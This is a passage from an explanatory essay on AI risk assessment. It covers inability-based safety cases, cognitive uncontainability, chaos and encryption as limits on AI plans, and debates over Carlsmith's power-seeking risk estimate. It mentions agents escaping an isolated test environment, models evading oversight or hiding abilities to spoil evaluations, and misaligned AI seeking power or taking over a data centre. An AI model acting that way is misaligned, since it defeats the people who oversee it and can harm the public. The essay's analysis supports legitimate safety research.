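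In arguments about misalignment, inability had become one claim among several. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but adds separate claims about their motives and the safeguards that would limit the damage. One of the eight claims is that the analysis of threats is sufficient, which raises the completeness problem again. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in hacking tests.

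*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a Google DeepMind safety case that relied on inability. It identifies many defeaters that would be fatal to an argument from inability alone. For instance, a model might get past oversight without human-like stealth, or tools and memory might give it abilities that the tested version lacked. The new version relies mainly on safeguards, and the paper describes the case for dropping the inability branch altogether as strong. Dropping it may go too far, because a real inability would still protect people if every safeguard failed, but it is hard to give the branch much weight when its evidence comes from a version of the model that nobody will use.

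### Plans nobody would think of

People might be unable to fill the gaps in a list of scenarios if the AI plans better than they do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people can't foresee all the strategies open to it. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, could play chess at least as well as it did.

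In a small enough domain, a person can work out every possibility, so even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. But Yudkowsky points out that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. An AI with internet access might win by paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

In the strong form of the problem, people wouldn't recognise the winning plan even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water through it. A drawing of an air conditioner would look useless to them, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. However carefully they listed ways to cool a house, they would miss air conditioning.

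Yudkowsky adds that an AI can surprise people without being cleverer than they are, since it may search in places where they don't look. There is already good evidence for this weaker claim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had poor judgement, but they found a way out of an isolated test environment, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts.

Taken to its conclusion, the objection would rule out every claim that an AI can't do something, including obviously true ones. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion article, therefore also gives arguments on the other side. People know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand where they come from, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. The objection is weaker in domains that people understand better. It is strong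 for human psychology and complicated software, where people keep discovering surprising weaknesses, and weak for the number of bytes a cable can carry.

### Limits that apply to any planner

AI Impacts, the research group that argued AI would depend on human workers, has looked for limits that no amount of intelligence could overcome. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) find some in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, as Amodei noted. For example, weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than historical averages.

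AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows how quickly small errors grow. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes one the size of a bumper. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and the same is true for a more intelligent player.

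Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that a superintelligence might still predict the average behaviour of a chaotic system or find patterns that people have missed, and that it is much harder to prove anything about a brain than about a pinball machine.

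The main reply is that an AI can avoid relying on the prediction. A commenter on the forum version, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, suggests that a capable planner would choose plans that don't require predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can sometimes control a system they can't predict. For instance, a rapid vibration will hold a chaotic double pendulum upright. The post also objects that the argument would apply equally to human planners, who face the same chaos and still achieve a great deal.

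Both sides seem to be right about different things. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a pinball's path, but taking over a data centre doesn't require that kind of prediction. A physical limit supports the argument that a model can't cause a harm only if the harm would require exceeding that limit. RAND's limit on nuclear warheads meets this condition, but only for the narrow question of extinction.

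### Encryption as an unproved limit

The security of most encryption depends on a conjecture that certain mathematical problems take far too long to solve. Cryptographers come to trust a system because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it. Encryption is therefore a less certain limit than a law of physics, and someone assessing an AI can't completely rule out that it could read a well-encrypted file without the key.

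On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved the replacement of their own systems' encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They didn't name the affected algorithms or describe their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

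According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so an estimate that treated this cryptography as an absolute barrier was wrong from the start. Most outdated estimates about AI are different. For example, a claim that models couldn't complete a long attack may have been true until an AI learned to do it.

The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses, but they still depend on conjectures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The researchers also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer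 Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought it was an excellent time for AI to become good at this work because researchers were still choosing the new systems, unless AI undermined "all of our hard problems altogether".

### Carlsmith's six premises

Most requirements for a catastrophe are neither clearly missing nor clearly present. An estimator can treat each one as a partial barrier, give it a probability, and multiply the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the claim that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

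| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
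| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

No single premise is a bottleneck here, since even the least likely have a 40% chance of being true. The total is low because it multiplies six moderate probabilities. Carlsmith asked readers to treat the figures as very tentative, and found that low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

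### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics think this method produces low numbers almost regardless of the subject. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

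Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so adding stages can make the overall probability as low as they like.

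Nate Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. A forecaster who gives each step about 50% to look reasonably uncertain will get a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ for an argument with n steps. Six steps give 1.5% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares worried that the number of steps had largely determined Carlsmith's estimate.

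Carlsmith anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the numbers to be consistent with his longer version. His better reply is that some predictions require many things to happen. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack should be tiny, and a single overall guess can hide how many separate events the outcome requires. He thinks any common cause that would make several steps succeed together should be a separate premise.

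In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an experienced forecaster wrote that better forecasters often split up questions, and that this corrects a tendency to overestimate how likely dramatic events are.

Soares ran a small test of the effect by estimating the risk both ways himself. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. That drop of eight percentage points is noticeable but far smaller than the gap between him and Carlsmith, most of which came from disagreement over the premises. In the three-step version, Soares gave a 95% probability that alignment is much harder than building something misaligned but attractive, while Carlsmith gave 35%.

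In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In the exchange with Soares, he wrote that he had been thinking of revising his probability for the fifth premise, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI might be more likely to lose control completely. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double the total. Other reviewers of the report gave probabilities with a median total of 9.15%, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, but their answers varied enormously and a few were reluctant to accept the six premises at all.

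*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many alternative routes to an outcome and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look likely. Soares showed that the estimate depends heavily on which outcome is split up. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture, then assigning these 50%, 75% and 60% leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival.

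A safety case also requires all of its claims to be true. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could give each claim a probability instead of treating it as established. A case with ten independent claims, each 95% likely, would have only a 60% chance of being right. In practice the claims are not independent, because a model hiding its abilities could invalidate every test result at once. This makes the whole case more than 60% likely to hold, but when one claim fails, many of the others may fail with it.
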